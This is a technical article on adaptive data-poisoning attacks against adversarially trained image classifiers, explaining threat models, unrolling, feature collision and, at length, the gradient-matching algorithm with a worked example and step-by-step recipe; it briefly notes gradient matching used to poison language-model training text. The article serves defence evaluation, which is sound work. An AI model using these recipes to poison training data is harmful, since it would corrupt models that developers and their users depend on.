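# Gradient matching and model retraining in adaptive attacks on adversarially trained models

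## What an attacker must predict when the defence is part of training

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Developers are exposed to this when they gather data automatically from sources they do not control, for example by scraping photographs from the web. Some defences, called training-time defences, keep the suspect data but change the training procedure so that tampered examples have less effect. Testing such a defence requires attacking it, and the attacker must choose how to tamper with the data before the defended model exists. Gradient matching and model retraining are two tools for predicting how that model will learn from the tampered data.

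*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants an image classifier to label one particular photograph of an otter as a dog. The attacker cannot alter that photograph or the victim's training code, but controls a few of the labrador photographs in the training set and changes their pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The labels stay correct, so a human checker passes the images. The victim then trains a new network on the full set, and that network labels the otter a dog. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attack worked with 0.1% of the training images altered and no pixel value changed by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The scenario is more worrying if the classifier screens luggage and the attacker wants one bag to pass as safe.

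This is targeted poisoning, with the otter photograph as the target and "dog" as the adversarial label. In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead teaches the model to respond to a trigger, often a small patch of pixels, and later adds it to any image they want the model to misclassify. This works on images the attacker had not chosen in advance, but it requires tampering at test time as well as during training. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, which a defender can notice before putting the model to use. Targeted poisoning barely changes overall accuracy, so it goes unnoticed until the model is given the target.

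### The threat model

The victim model is the model the defender trains on the poisoned data. The attacker has to act before this model exists, so they train a separate surrogate model and use it to work out which changes to the data would have the effect they want.

Two numbers limit those changes. The attack radius, ε, is the most the attacker may change any pixel, and the poison budget is the share of the training set the attacker may modify. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues keep ε at 16 or below, about 6% of the full brightness range, and the budget usually under 1%. Researchers still use similar limits. *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, uses gradient matching as one of its benchmark attacks, at radii of 8, 16 and 22. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it poisons 500 of the 50,000 training images, or 1%.

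Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term data poisoning only for attacks that change the data and leave the training procedure to the victim. It adds that many attack papers assume the attacker knows that procedure. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* knows the network's architecture but not its initial weights, the order of the training batches or the random crops and flips applied to the images. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), the attacker sees all the training data and knows which defence the victim uses, but does not know the architecture. Success rates obtained under such different assumptions are hard to compare.

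How much of the network the victim retrains matters at least as much. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, distinguish three scenarios, in order of increasing difficulty for the attacker:

- **Last layer only** (often "transfer"). The victim takes a pre-trained network, freezes it, and trains a new final layer on the poisoned data. The attacker can know the frozen part exactly.
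- **Fine-tuning.** The victim starts from the same pre-trained network but updates every layer, so its internal features drift away from the ones the attacker measured.
- **From scratch.** The victim starts from random weights, and the attacker knows no part of the final network in advance.

Some older attacks perturb poisons until their features inside the network resemble the target's. These attacks work well when those features are frozen, but much worse when the victim trains from scratch.

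Evaluators summarise an attack by its poison success, the share of trials in which the target receives the adversarial label. In the 2021 experiments, Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting, each with a randomly chosen target and a separately trained victim. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that targets differ substantially in how easily poisoning affects them, which an average over trials can hide.

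### One optimisation problem inside another

The attacker's task is a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of another one. For a single target it reads

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big).$$

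Here $F(x, \theta)$ is the network's output for image $x$ when its weights are $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is small when the output agrees with the label. $\Delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th of the $N$ training images. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the permitted changes, which alter each pixel by at most ε and leave images outside the poison budget untouched. The part after "subject to" is the inner problem, the victim's ordinary training on data that contains poisons. The part before it is the outer problem, in which the attacker looks for changes that make the trained network give the target $x^t$ the label $y^{\text{adv}}$.

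The attacker would like to solve this by gradient descent on the pixels. But the changes $\Delta$ enter the outer objective only through the trained weights, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\Delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \Delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the target with its adversarial label. The factor on the right is cheap. The factor $\partial\theta / \partial\Delta$ describes how the final weights of the network would move if one pixel of one training image changed slightly, and that is a question about the entire training run.

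Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* why the classical answer fails for deep networks. At an exact minimum of the training loss the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition gives a linear system for the missing factor. Solving the system directly means inverting a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights and memory proportional to the square. For a network of ten million weights, the matrix has $10^{14}$ entries and takes up about 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Some methods avoid writing the matrix out, but they still assume that training has reached its minimum to good numerical accuracy, and deep network training generally stops well short of that.

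The other approach is to treat training as one long computation and backpropagate through all of it. This requires the intermediate results of every training step. Storing them takes terabytes even for a toy network on MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The attacker must also recompute the gradient after each change to the poisons. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided storing all of these results by cutting training short and running it backwards, recomputing earlier weights from later ones. Their experiments were small (1,000 training digits for a linear classifier, plus a proof of concept on a convolutional network). Engstrom and colleagues object that many common optimisers are not reversible and that reversal causes numerical precision problems.

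In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues found a way to compute the exact gradient through a long training run, so the word "infeasible" now needs some qualification. Their algorithm, REPLAY, keeps a few saved states and re-runs stretches of training to recover the rest. For $T$ training steps it needs $1 + \log_k(T)$ training runs, where $k$ is a constant the user picks. With a thousand steps and $k = 10$, that is four runs. Differentiating through each step takes additional compute.

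For standard training procedures, the exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation, so the researchers had to alter the network's design to make them informative. Their attack on the altered network's overall accuracy modified 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and cut test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same poisons cut an unaltered network's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, so the smoothed training procedure approximated the ordinary one fairly well. But these attacks could change pixels by any amount within the valid range, and the victims were trained without adversarial training. A defence that runs its own optimisation inside every training step would add computation for the attacker to differentiate through or approximate.

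### Two defences called adversarial training

Evasion adversarial training began as a defence against adversarial examples, test inputs that an attacker perturbs slightly so that a finished model gets them wrong. At each training step the defender perturbs the inputs, within a defence radius ε0, so as to raise the model's loss, and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. In symbols, the defender solves

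$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_0} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x + \delta, \theta),\, y\big) \right],$$

where the maximum runs over perturbations $\delta$ that move no pixel by more than ε0.

Poison adversarial training, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2021 under the name poison immunity, trains the model to resist poisoned training data instead of perturbed test inputs. In each batch, the defender treats some examples as stand-in targets, turns the others into poisons against the current model, and trains on all of them with their correct labels. The defender does not know the real target and does not need data known to be clean.

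Either defence replaces the inner problem. With evasion adversarial training, the weights the attacker has to anticipate are no longer those of ordinary training but

$$\theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_0} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i + \delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big).$$

The victim trains on a copy of the attacker's image $x_i + \Delta_i$ that the defender has shifted again, in a direction that depends on the model's current state. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poisons made for ordinary training lose their effect under this defence. Poison adversarial training repeatedly trains the model to predict the correct label in the presence of other poisons, and a surrogate trained in the ordinary way misrepresents that process too.

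An attacker who ignores the defence will probably fail, but that failure is very weak evidence that the defence works. Geiping and colleagues call their own defence exceedingly effective against attackers who rely on an ordinary surrogate, but add that most changes to the training procedure would have the same effect, including extra data augmentation or a different learning rate. Low poison success against such attackers shows only that they optimised for the wrong training run.

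### Adaptive attacks

The remedy is an adaptive attack. The idea comes from research on test-time attacks, where *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, made this a standard for evaluation. They borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a defender may keep a key secret but should assume that the attacker knows the method. They argue that resisting attacks not adapted to the defence is necessary but not sufficient, and that running existing attacks with default settings is not a serious test. One of their reasons is gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker's optimiser without removing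 the weakness, so the attack fails even though a successful perturbation exists.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen recently published defences they examined, although almost all of these had passed some adaptive test. Researchers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

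In 2021 Geiping and colleagues criticised the field for applying the principle less rigorously to data poisoning than to test-time attacks. The criticism still holds, at least for backdoors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of backdoor defences, found that their designers almost never tested them against attackers aware of the defence. It also re-ran selected defences on harder datasets and against adaptive, stealthy attacks, and they performed substantially worse than their published claims. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies language models, similarly argues that many evaluations use attackers who choose the examples to poison at random or by a crude heuristic, which can drastically understate the vulnerability.

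Neglect may explain part of the lag, but adaptive poisoning is also technically harder. Someone attacking a finished model under the usual white-box assumption has the defended model and can compute its gradients, masked or not. An attacker who poisons the training set knows at most the architecture, the defence and all its settings, but not the random initial weights or the order of the batches, and cannot in practice differentiate through the defended training run. The attacker therefore has to approximate the victim's response with a surrogate model, a simpler objective such as the match between two gradients, or both.

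An attack on a training-time defence can fail for two reasons. The defence may be sound, so that no permitted change to the data would have taught the defended model the adversarial label. Or such a change may exist, but the attacker's approximation was too poor to find it. The evaluator may record the same result in both cases, such as no successes in twenty trials.

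## Choosing how to approximate the defender's training

An evaluator who cannot differentiate through the whole defended training run has to approximate it. Some methods assume that training reaches an exact minimum, some compute only the next few training steps, and others assume that the network's internal features will barely change. The right choice depends on the model's size, how much of it the victim retrains, and whether the attacker wants one wrong label or a worse model overall.

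### Exact gradients for small models

If training reaches the minimum of its loss, and that minimum is unique, the classical approach of setting the training gradient to zero gives the exact response of the trained weights to a change in the data:

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial \Delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial \theta\, \partial \Delta}, \qquad H = \nabla^2_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}.$$

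The Hessian matrix $H$ grows too large for a deep network. Researchers call the gradient obtained this way a hypergradient. Early attacks on support vector machines and other classical models also tackled the bilevel problem directly. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), these attacks required an inner problem that the attacker could solve exactly.

Linear regression still meets that requirement. In ridge regression, the victim minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The Hessian is $X^\top X/n + \lambda I$, where $X$ holds the $n$ training inputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Hessian has one row and one column per input feature, so a model with fifty inputs needs a matrix of 2,500 entries. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) note in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression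 Settings* that inverting this matrix is the computationally demanding part of one earlier attack on linear regression. Even so, it takes far less computation than it would for a deep network.

Their own attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and tries to raise the model's prediction error while keeping the poisoned points hard to detect. These attacks bypassed published defences, and some defended models did worse than an undefended one. If a defence fails against an attack that ignores it, the evaluator doesn't need an adaptive attack. The quality of the approximation starts to matter only when an attack that ignores the defence fails.

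Evasion adversarial training does not make a linear model much harder to analyse. The perturbation that most increases the squared error moves every input by the full defence radius, in a direction that depends only on the signs of its weight and of the current error. The inner maximum therefore has a closed form:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_0} \big(w^\top (x+\delta) - y\big)^2 = \big(|w^\top x - y| + \varepsilon_0 \|w\|_1\big)^2.$$

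The attacker can differentiate this formula wherever the error and the weights are non-zero. For a deep network, the worst perturbation has no such formula, so even an exact method such as REPLAY would have to account for the optimiser that the defender runs inside every training step.

### Unrolling a few training steps

Unrolling replaces the full training run with a few explicit steps. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) made this work for deep image classifiers in *MetaPoison*. Starting from some weights $\theta_0$, their attack takes two ordinary training steps on the poisoned data and then measures the adversarial loss:

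$$\begin{aligned}
\theta_1 &= \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\Delta; \theta_0), \\
\theta_2 &= \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\Delta; \theta_1), \\
\Delta &\leftarrow \Delta - \beta \nabla_\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the victim's learning rate and $\beta$ is the attacker's. $\theta_2$ is now an explicit function of the pixel changes, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the last gradient. After each update, the attack projects the poisons back into the permitted range.

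Huang and colleagues look ahead only two steps, although full training takes about 100,000. They cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error of such a short look-ahead shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, and separate work showing that numerical errors build up with each additional one. They also argue that even a long and accurate look-ahead would describe only the surrogate's training. Poisons optimised against one surrogate at one stage of training overfit to it and fail on networks that start from other random weights.

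Their solution uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from almost untrained to about 23 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Each pixel update averages the adversarial loss over all 24. Every surrogate then trains for one more epoch on clean data, and any that reaches the end of the schedule restarts from new random weights. Over 60 such updates, this optimizes the poisons against many different networks at many points in training.

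This produced the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, success ranged from 40% to 90% across the architectures and class pairs tested. The attacker could change pixels by up to 8 and also shift colours slightly, so the limits were looser than a plain ε of 8. Data augmentation and large changes to the victim's learning rate or batch size reduced success only somewhat. For fine-tuning, 25 poisons among 50,000 images gave 100% success.

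The difficulty is cost. Geiping and colleagues count it in epochs of normal training. Each pixel update requires two unrolled steps and one clean step for every surrogate, and each unrolled step processes the whole dataset. They double the count for backpropagation, which gives

$$3 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 8{,}640 \text{ epochs}.$$

Training the surrogates to their staggered starting points adds $0 + 1 + \dots + 23 = 276$ epochs, for a total of 8,916. (The paper gives 253 and 8,893, apparently because its sum stops one term early.) The doubling overstates the compute for the clean step, since nobody backpropagates through the attack there. If that step were not doubled, the main term would be 7,200. Huang and colleagues leave out the clean step and count 5,760 passes per poison. On any of these counts, the attacker does as much work as well over a hundred of the 40-epoch training runs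 that Geiping and colleagues use for their victim models.

Huang and colleagues' method is practical on a small six-layer network, where it needed about six GPU-hours to make 500 poisons for CIFAR-10. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 500 GPU-days for an 18-layer network on ImageNet, compared with less than four GPU-hours for gradient matching.

An evaluator could include the defence in each unrolled step, so that the surrogates are trained the way the defended victim will be. But evasion adversarial training commonly uses ten optimisation steps per batch, which makes each training step take roughly eleven times as much computation. The total would approach 100,000 epochs, not counting the computation needed to differentiate through the defender's optimiser. Unrolling therefore suits small models and datasets, where it can also be used to check the result when an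 attack that needs less computation has failed.

### Colliding with the target's features

Feature collision avoids simulating training at all. In the attack known as Poison Frogs, the attacker perturbs a training image until the network represents it in nearly the same way as the target:

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| \phi(x + \Delta) - \phi(x^t) \big\|^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers that the network passes to its final layer for image $x$. If the victim trains a new final layer that labels the poison "dog", that layer will probably label the target "dog" too, because it receives almost the same input for both. Bullseye Polytope, a later version, surrounds the target with several poisons in this feature space.

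The argument requires $\phi$ to stay nearly fixed. When the victim trains from scratch, it learns a new $\phi$, and images that coincided in the surrogate's features need not coincide in the victim's. Geiping and colleagues measured the consequences on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poison budget. They made poisons for ten targets, trained eight new victims on each poisoned dataset, and obtained these success rates, with standard errors in brackets:

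| Attack objective | 18-layer ResNet, ε = 16 | Six-layer network, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% (3.9) | 86.25% (9.4) |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% (8.3) | 35% (11.0) |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% (3.6) | 78.75% (7.7) |
| Poison Frogs | 1.25% (1.2) | 52.5% (12.9) |

The feature-collision objectives almost never worked on the ResNet. They did much better on the six-layer network, but the attacker also had twice the perturbation radius there, so the improvement may be due to the difference in depth, the larger perturbations, or both.

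Geiping and colleagues ran Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope inside their own attack pipeline, changing only the objective. This isolates the effect of the objective well but does not reproduce the original attacks. A separate benchmark supports the result for Poison Frogs. In 100 fixed trials at ε = 8 on an 18-layer ResNet, the benchmark's designers recorded no successes for Poison Frogs, while gradient matching with one surrogate reached 45%.

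The MetaPoison figures are weaker evidence about how well unrolling works. They come from the original code, whose settings Huang and colleagues had tuned for a radius of 8 plus colour changes. MetaPoison seemed to overfit at a radius of 32, so the figure in the right-hand column comes from a run at 16. Huang and colleagues themselves reported 72% on a 20-layer ResNet for one pair of classes, without data augmentation.

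None of the victim models in the table used adversarial training. The ranking is a reason to try gradient matching first against a defended model, but the order may change.

Feature collision is still a sensible choice when the victim retrains only the last layer. This is true even if the frozen layers come from a public, adversarially trained network, because the attacker can download that network too.

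### Attacking overall performance

An attacker who wants a model to perform worse overall has different options. Much of this work is framed as data protection. Someone who publishes photographs adds noise to them so that anyone who trains on them without permission gets a poor classifier. The attacker can usually alter all or most of the training set, far more than the 1% typical of targeted poisoning.

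One method adds error-minimising noise, which makes the images too easy. The noise acts as a shortcut to the label, the training loss falls quickly, and the model learns little about the images themselves. Evasion adversarial training largely removes this effect, because the defender's perturbations disrupt the shortcut. Fu, He and colleagues responded in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) by building the defence into the attacker's optimisation. Their robust error-minimising noise comes from a surrogate trained on the objective

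$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \min_{\|\Delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_0} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i + \delta_i, \theta),\, y_i\big).$$

The innermost maximum is taken over the defender's perturbation, which raises the loss. The attacker's noise $\Delta_i$ and the surrogate's weights are both chosen to lower the loss under that perturbation. The attacker alternates between training the surrogate and updating the noise, then uses the trained surrogate to compute the noise for each image.

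The attack radius $\varepsilon$ has to exceed the defence radius $\varepsilon_0$. Otherwise, the defender's perturbation can be $\delta_i = -\Delta_i$, which restores the original image. The maximum loss over $\delta_i$ is then at least as large as the loss on the clean image, so no permitted noise can push the objective below that level.

Zhang and colleagues re-ran this attack on CIFAR-10, using noise of radius 8 against a defender that trained with radius 4. The noise cut accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.8% to 51.4%, and on adversarially perturbed images from 67.2% to 31.9%. When the defender doubled its radius to 8, accuracy on ordinary images was 83.7%, slightly above the 81.5% the same defender reached with clean training data. Accuracy on perturbed images was still 12.5 percentage points lower than with clean training data. The researchers recorded the best accuracy reached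 during training, because a defender can stop early and final accuracies would have overstated the damage.

The attacker has to publish the noise before the defender chooses a radius, so the defender can respond by choosing a larger one. But even without poisons, raising the radius from 4 to 8 lowers ordinary accuracy on clean data from 88.8% to 81.5%.

Making the noise took 32.4 hours, mostly because of the three nested optimisations. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) trains the noise against random perturbations instead, although its surrogate still minimises an adversarial loss. Zhang and colleagues tried a visible sticker that covers 3% of each image and whose pixels can take any value. Making the sticker requires only an ordinary surrogate and half an hour of computation. It cut ordinary accuracy to 63.7% against the defender with radius 8, but did less harm than the invisible noise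 at radius 4. An evaluator can use it only if the threat model permits visible changes.

### Attacking robustness instead of accuracy

An attacker can also target the robustness that evasion adversarial training is meant to provide, while leaving ordinary accuracy intact. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) do so in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* with what they call hypocritical perturbations. The attacker trains one surrogate, fixes its weights $\theta_c$, and solves a single-level problem for each image:

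$$\min_{\|\Delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i + \Delta_i, \theta_c),\, y_i\big).$$

These changes strengthen non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Tao and colleagues show why this works in a simple two-class model. Suppose a weak feature normally points towards the correct class with average strength η, and the attacker raises that strength to η + ε throughout the training data. Adversarial training with radius ε can reduce the strength by at most ε, so the feature remains useful and the model learns to rely on it. At test time the feature's average strength is only η, and a perturbation larger than η reverses it.

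On CIFAR-10, with the attack and defence radii both at 8, ordinary accuracy rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of test-time attacks, fell from 47.0% to 35.4%. A defender who checks only ordinary accuracy would think the data had improved. Four earlier kinds of training noise left accuracy under AutoAttack between 44.8% and 47.3%.

Of the radii Tao and colleagues tried, training the surrogate with a radius of 2 did the most damage. This surrogate was only slightly robust, but it worked better than one trained with the victim's own radius of 8, so copying the defence exactly was not the best approximation, at least for this attack. An earlier group had also used adversarially trained surrogates but failed to produce an effective attack. Tao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the group's use of perturbations that raised the surrogate's loss instead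 of lowering it. Judging the defence by that first attempt would have overestimated its strength.

The defender can again respond by training with a larger radius. A radius of ε + η is enough in the simple model, and 2ε is enough for any data, because every test image within ε of the original lies within 2ε of the poisoned version. In the experiments, a radius of 14 restored accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.6%, with ordinary accuracy at 80.0%. Tao and colleagues warn that finding a suitable radius takes time and that larger radii reduce ordinary accuracy.

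The attack also depends on the attacker controlling most of the training data. When 80% of the training images were clean, accuracy under a simpler test-time attack was 50.6%, the same as with no poisoning. Hypocritical perturbations are therefore a poor test of a defence against an attacker who can alter only 1% of the training set.

### Matching the method to the test

Gradient matching is the natural starting point for targeted poisoning of a deep network trained from scratch. It needs only one trained surrogate and differentiates through the poisons alone, without unrolling any training steps. If the dataset is small enough, the attacker can then try unrolling, which relies on a different assumption.

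| Method | Assumption about the victim's training | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hypergradient | Training reaches a unique minimum | Solving a linear system with one row per weight at every update | Linear regression and other small convex models |
| Unrolling (MetaPoison) | A two-step look-ahead, averaged over 24 surrogates, represents the full run | About 8,900 epochs without a defence | Targeted poisoning on small datasets; checking a cheaper attack |
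| Feature collision (Poison Frogs, Bullseye Polytope) | Internal features stay nearly fixed | One pre-trained network, plus optimisation of the poisons | Victims that retrain only the last layer, and some fine-tuning |
| Gradient matching | Gradients aligned at the surrogate's weights stay aligned as the victim trains | Under four GPU-hours on ImageNet with a public pre-trained network | Targeted poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch |
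| Robust error-minimising noise | The defence radius is known and smaller than the attack radius | 32.4 hours on CIFAR-10 | Lowering accuracy when the attacker controls most of the data |
| Hypocritical perturbations | The victim relies on the same fragile features as a slightly robust surrogate | Ten epochs of adversarial training, then about 100 optimisation steps per image | Lowering robustness when the attacker controls most of the data |

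## How gradient matching works

If the attacker could add any image with any label to the training set, they would add the otter photograph labelled "dog". Deep networks can fit almost any training data, so the victim model would learn this label too. The threat model doesn't allow adding that image, so the attacker has to find permitted changes to the labrador photographs that affect training as the mislabelled image would.

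A training example influences the network only through its gradient. At each step the victim computes how the loss on a batch of examples would change with each weight, then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Two examples with the same gradient at the current weights have the same effect on that step, however different they look. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues therefore start from the condition

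$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The left side is the gradient that the mislabelled target would contribute. The right side is the average gradient of the $P$ poisons, which keep their correct labels. If the two sides matched at every $\theta$ that training passes through, each step that lowered the loss on the poisons would also lower the adversarial loss.

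No small set of pixel changes can achieve this, partly because the size of the gradients varies enormously over the course of training. Geiping and colleagues relax the condition in two ways. They match only the direction of the gradients, and they do so at a single $\theta$, the weights of a surrogate model that has already been through ordinary training on clean data. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1-\frac{\Big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)\Big\rangle}{\Big\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big\|\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)\Big\|}.$$

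The fraction is the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas feature collision compares only the features that reach the final layer.

The surrogate's weights stay fixed, so the attacker needs to compute the target's gradient only once. Each update of the poisons then requires computing their own gradient and using automatic differentiation, with a further backward pass, to differentiate it with respect to their pixels. The objective doesn't include the rest of the training set. It can also be applied to inputs other than images. *Winter Soldier* (2025) uses it to craft training text for language models, optimising continuous vectors that stand in for the discrete tokens.

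### A worked example

The mechanism is easy to follow in a model with two inputs and two weights. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the model use the logistic loss, whose gradient has a simple form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;x,y)=\log\big(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x}\big),\qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{\,y\,\theta\cdot x}}.$$

The weights start at $\theta=(0,0)$, where the denominator is 2. The target is $(1,2)$, and the attacker wants the model to label it +1. Its adversarial gradient is therefore $-\tfrac12(1,2)=(-0.5,-1)$. The attacker controls one training example, $(2,-1)$, whose correct label is +1, and may change each coordinate by at most 0.5.

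Before any change to the poison, its gradient is $(-1,\,0.5)$. The inner product with the target's gradient is $0.5-0.5=0$, so the alignment is zero. A training step of size 1 moves the weights to $(1,-0.5)$. The model's output for the target is still $1\times1-0.5\times2=0$, so the adversarial loss stays at $\log 2\approx0.693$.

The best permitted change for alignment adds 0.5 to both coordinates and gives $(2.5,-0.5)$. The alignment is now

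$$\frac{2.5\times1-0.5\times2}{\sqrt{6.5}\,\sqrt{5}}=\frac{1.5}{5.70}\approx0.26.$$

A step of size 1 on this poison moves the weights to $(1.25,-0.25)$. The output for the target becomes 0.75 and its adversarial loss falls to $\log(1+e^{-0.75})\approx0.387$. This step trains the victim on one correctly labelled example, which still looks much more like the original than like the target. It nevertheless moves the victim's output for the target, which was not in its training data, towards the wrong label.

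### Why direction works better than distance

The attacker could instead minimise the squared Euclidean distance between the gradients, which is a more literal version of the original condition. In the example, this leads to a different poison and a worse attack:

| Poison | Alignment | Squared distance between gradients | Adversarial loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,-1)$, unchanged | 0 | 2.5 | 0.693 |
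| $(2.5,-0.5)$, best alignment | 0.26 | 2.125 | 0.387 |
| $(1.5,-0.5)$, smallest distance | 0.14 | 1.625 | 0.576 |

The distance objective lowers the first coordinate where the cosine objective raises it. This is because, if a poison's gradient can reach an alignment of only $c$ with the target's, the distance between them is smallest when the poison's gradient is $c$ times as long as the target's. With a small attack radius, $c$ is low, so the distance objective favours short gradients, which have little influence on training.

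On real networks the difference is large. With an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a 1% poison budget and an attack radius of 16, Geiping and colleagues measured 91.25% poison success for the cosine objective and 61.25% for Euclidean distance. When they varied the ResNet's base width, which is normally 64 channels, Euclidean distance did better below a width of 16, so anyone testing a defence on a deliberately small network has reason to run both objectives. Only the cosine objective's success increased with width. They interpret this as the cosine objective exploiting the greater capacity of wide networks, though that doesn't really explain the pattern.

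There is also a case for matching the gradients' length as well as their direction. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, point out that a trained surrogate already classifies the poisons correctly, so their gradients start out small, while the mislabelled target has a large one. Poison gradients that point in the right direction may then be too small to outweigh those of the clean data. Their attack minimises the product of the cosine distance and the squared Euclidean distance. They tested it on a harder task, in which the target is a physical car that the victim model may have to classify from angles the attacker never photographed. Averaged over four models on CIFAR-10, it outperformed *Witches' Brew* by 19.49%, and they report that it also did best in the usual setting with a single target image.

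These results are compatible because Euclidean distance pulls the poisons' gradient towards a length of $c$ times the target's, which shortens it in the worked example but lengthens it when it starts close to zero. Minimizing this distance alone can also improve the match in length while worsening the match in direction. Multiplying it by the cosine distance makes such a change less effective at lowering the loss.

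### The algorithm

The full attack adds a few practical steps to the objective:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data, or download one, and compute the target's gradient for the adversarial label.
2. Choose $P$ training images whose correct label is already the adversarial label. For the otter, these are dog photographs.
3. Start from random pixel changes within the attack radius.
4. Apply a random shift, crop and possibly a horizontal flip to each poison, then compute $\mathcal{B}$.
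5. Update the pixels with signed Adam, a version of the common Adam optimiser that uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Then project the result back into the permitted range.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for 250 updates with a decreasing step size.
7. Run the whole optimisation eight times from different random starts and keep the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

Step 2 makes the attack easier because training on a dog photograph already makes the network more likely to output "dog". The pixel changes have to make that effect apply to the target.

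Cutting the number of updates from 250 to 50 lowered the attack's success rate from 91.25% to 40%, so an evaluator who shortens the optimisation to save time can easily make a vulnerable model look safe. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which had helped MetaPoison, lowered the success rate from 91.25% to 77.5%.

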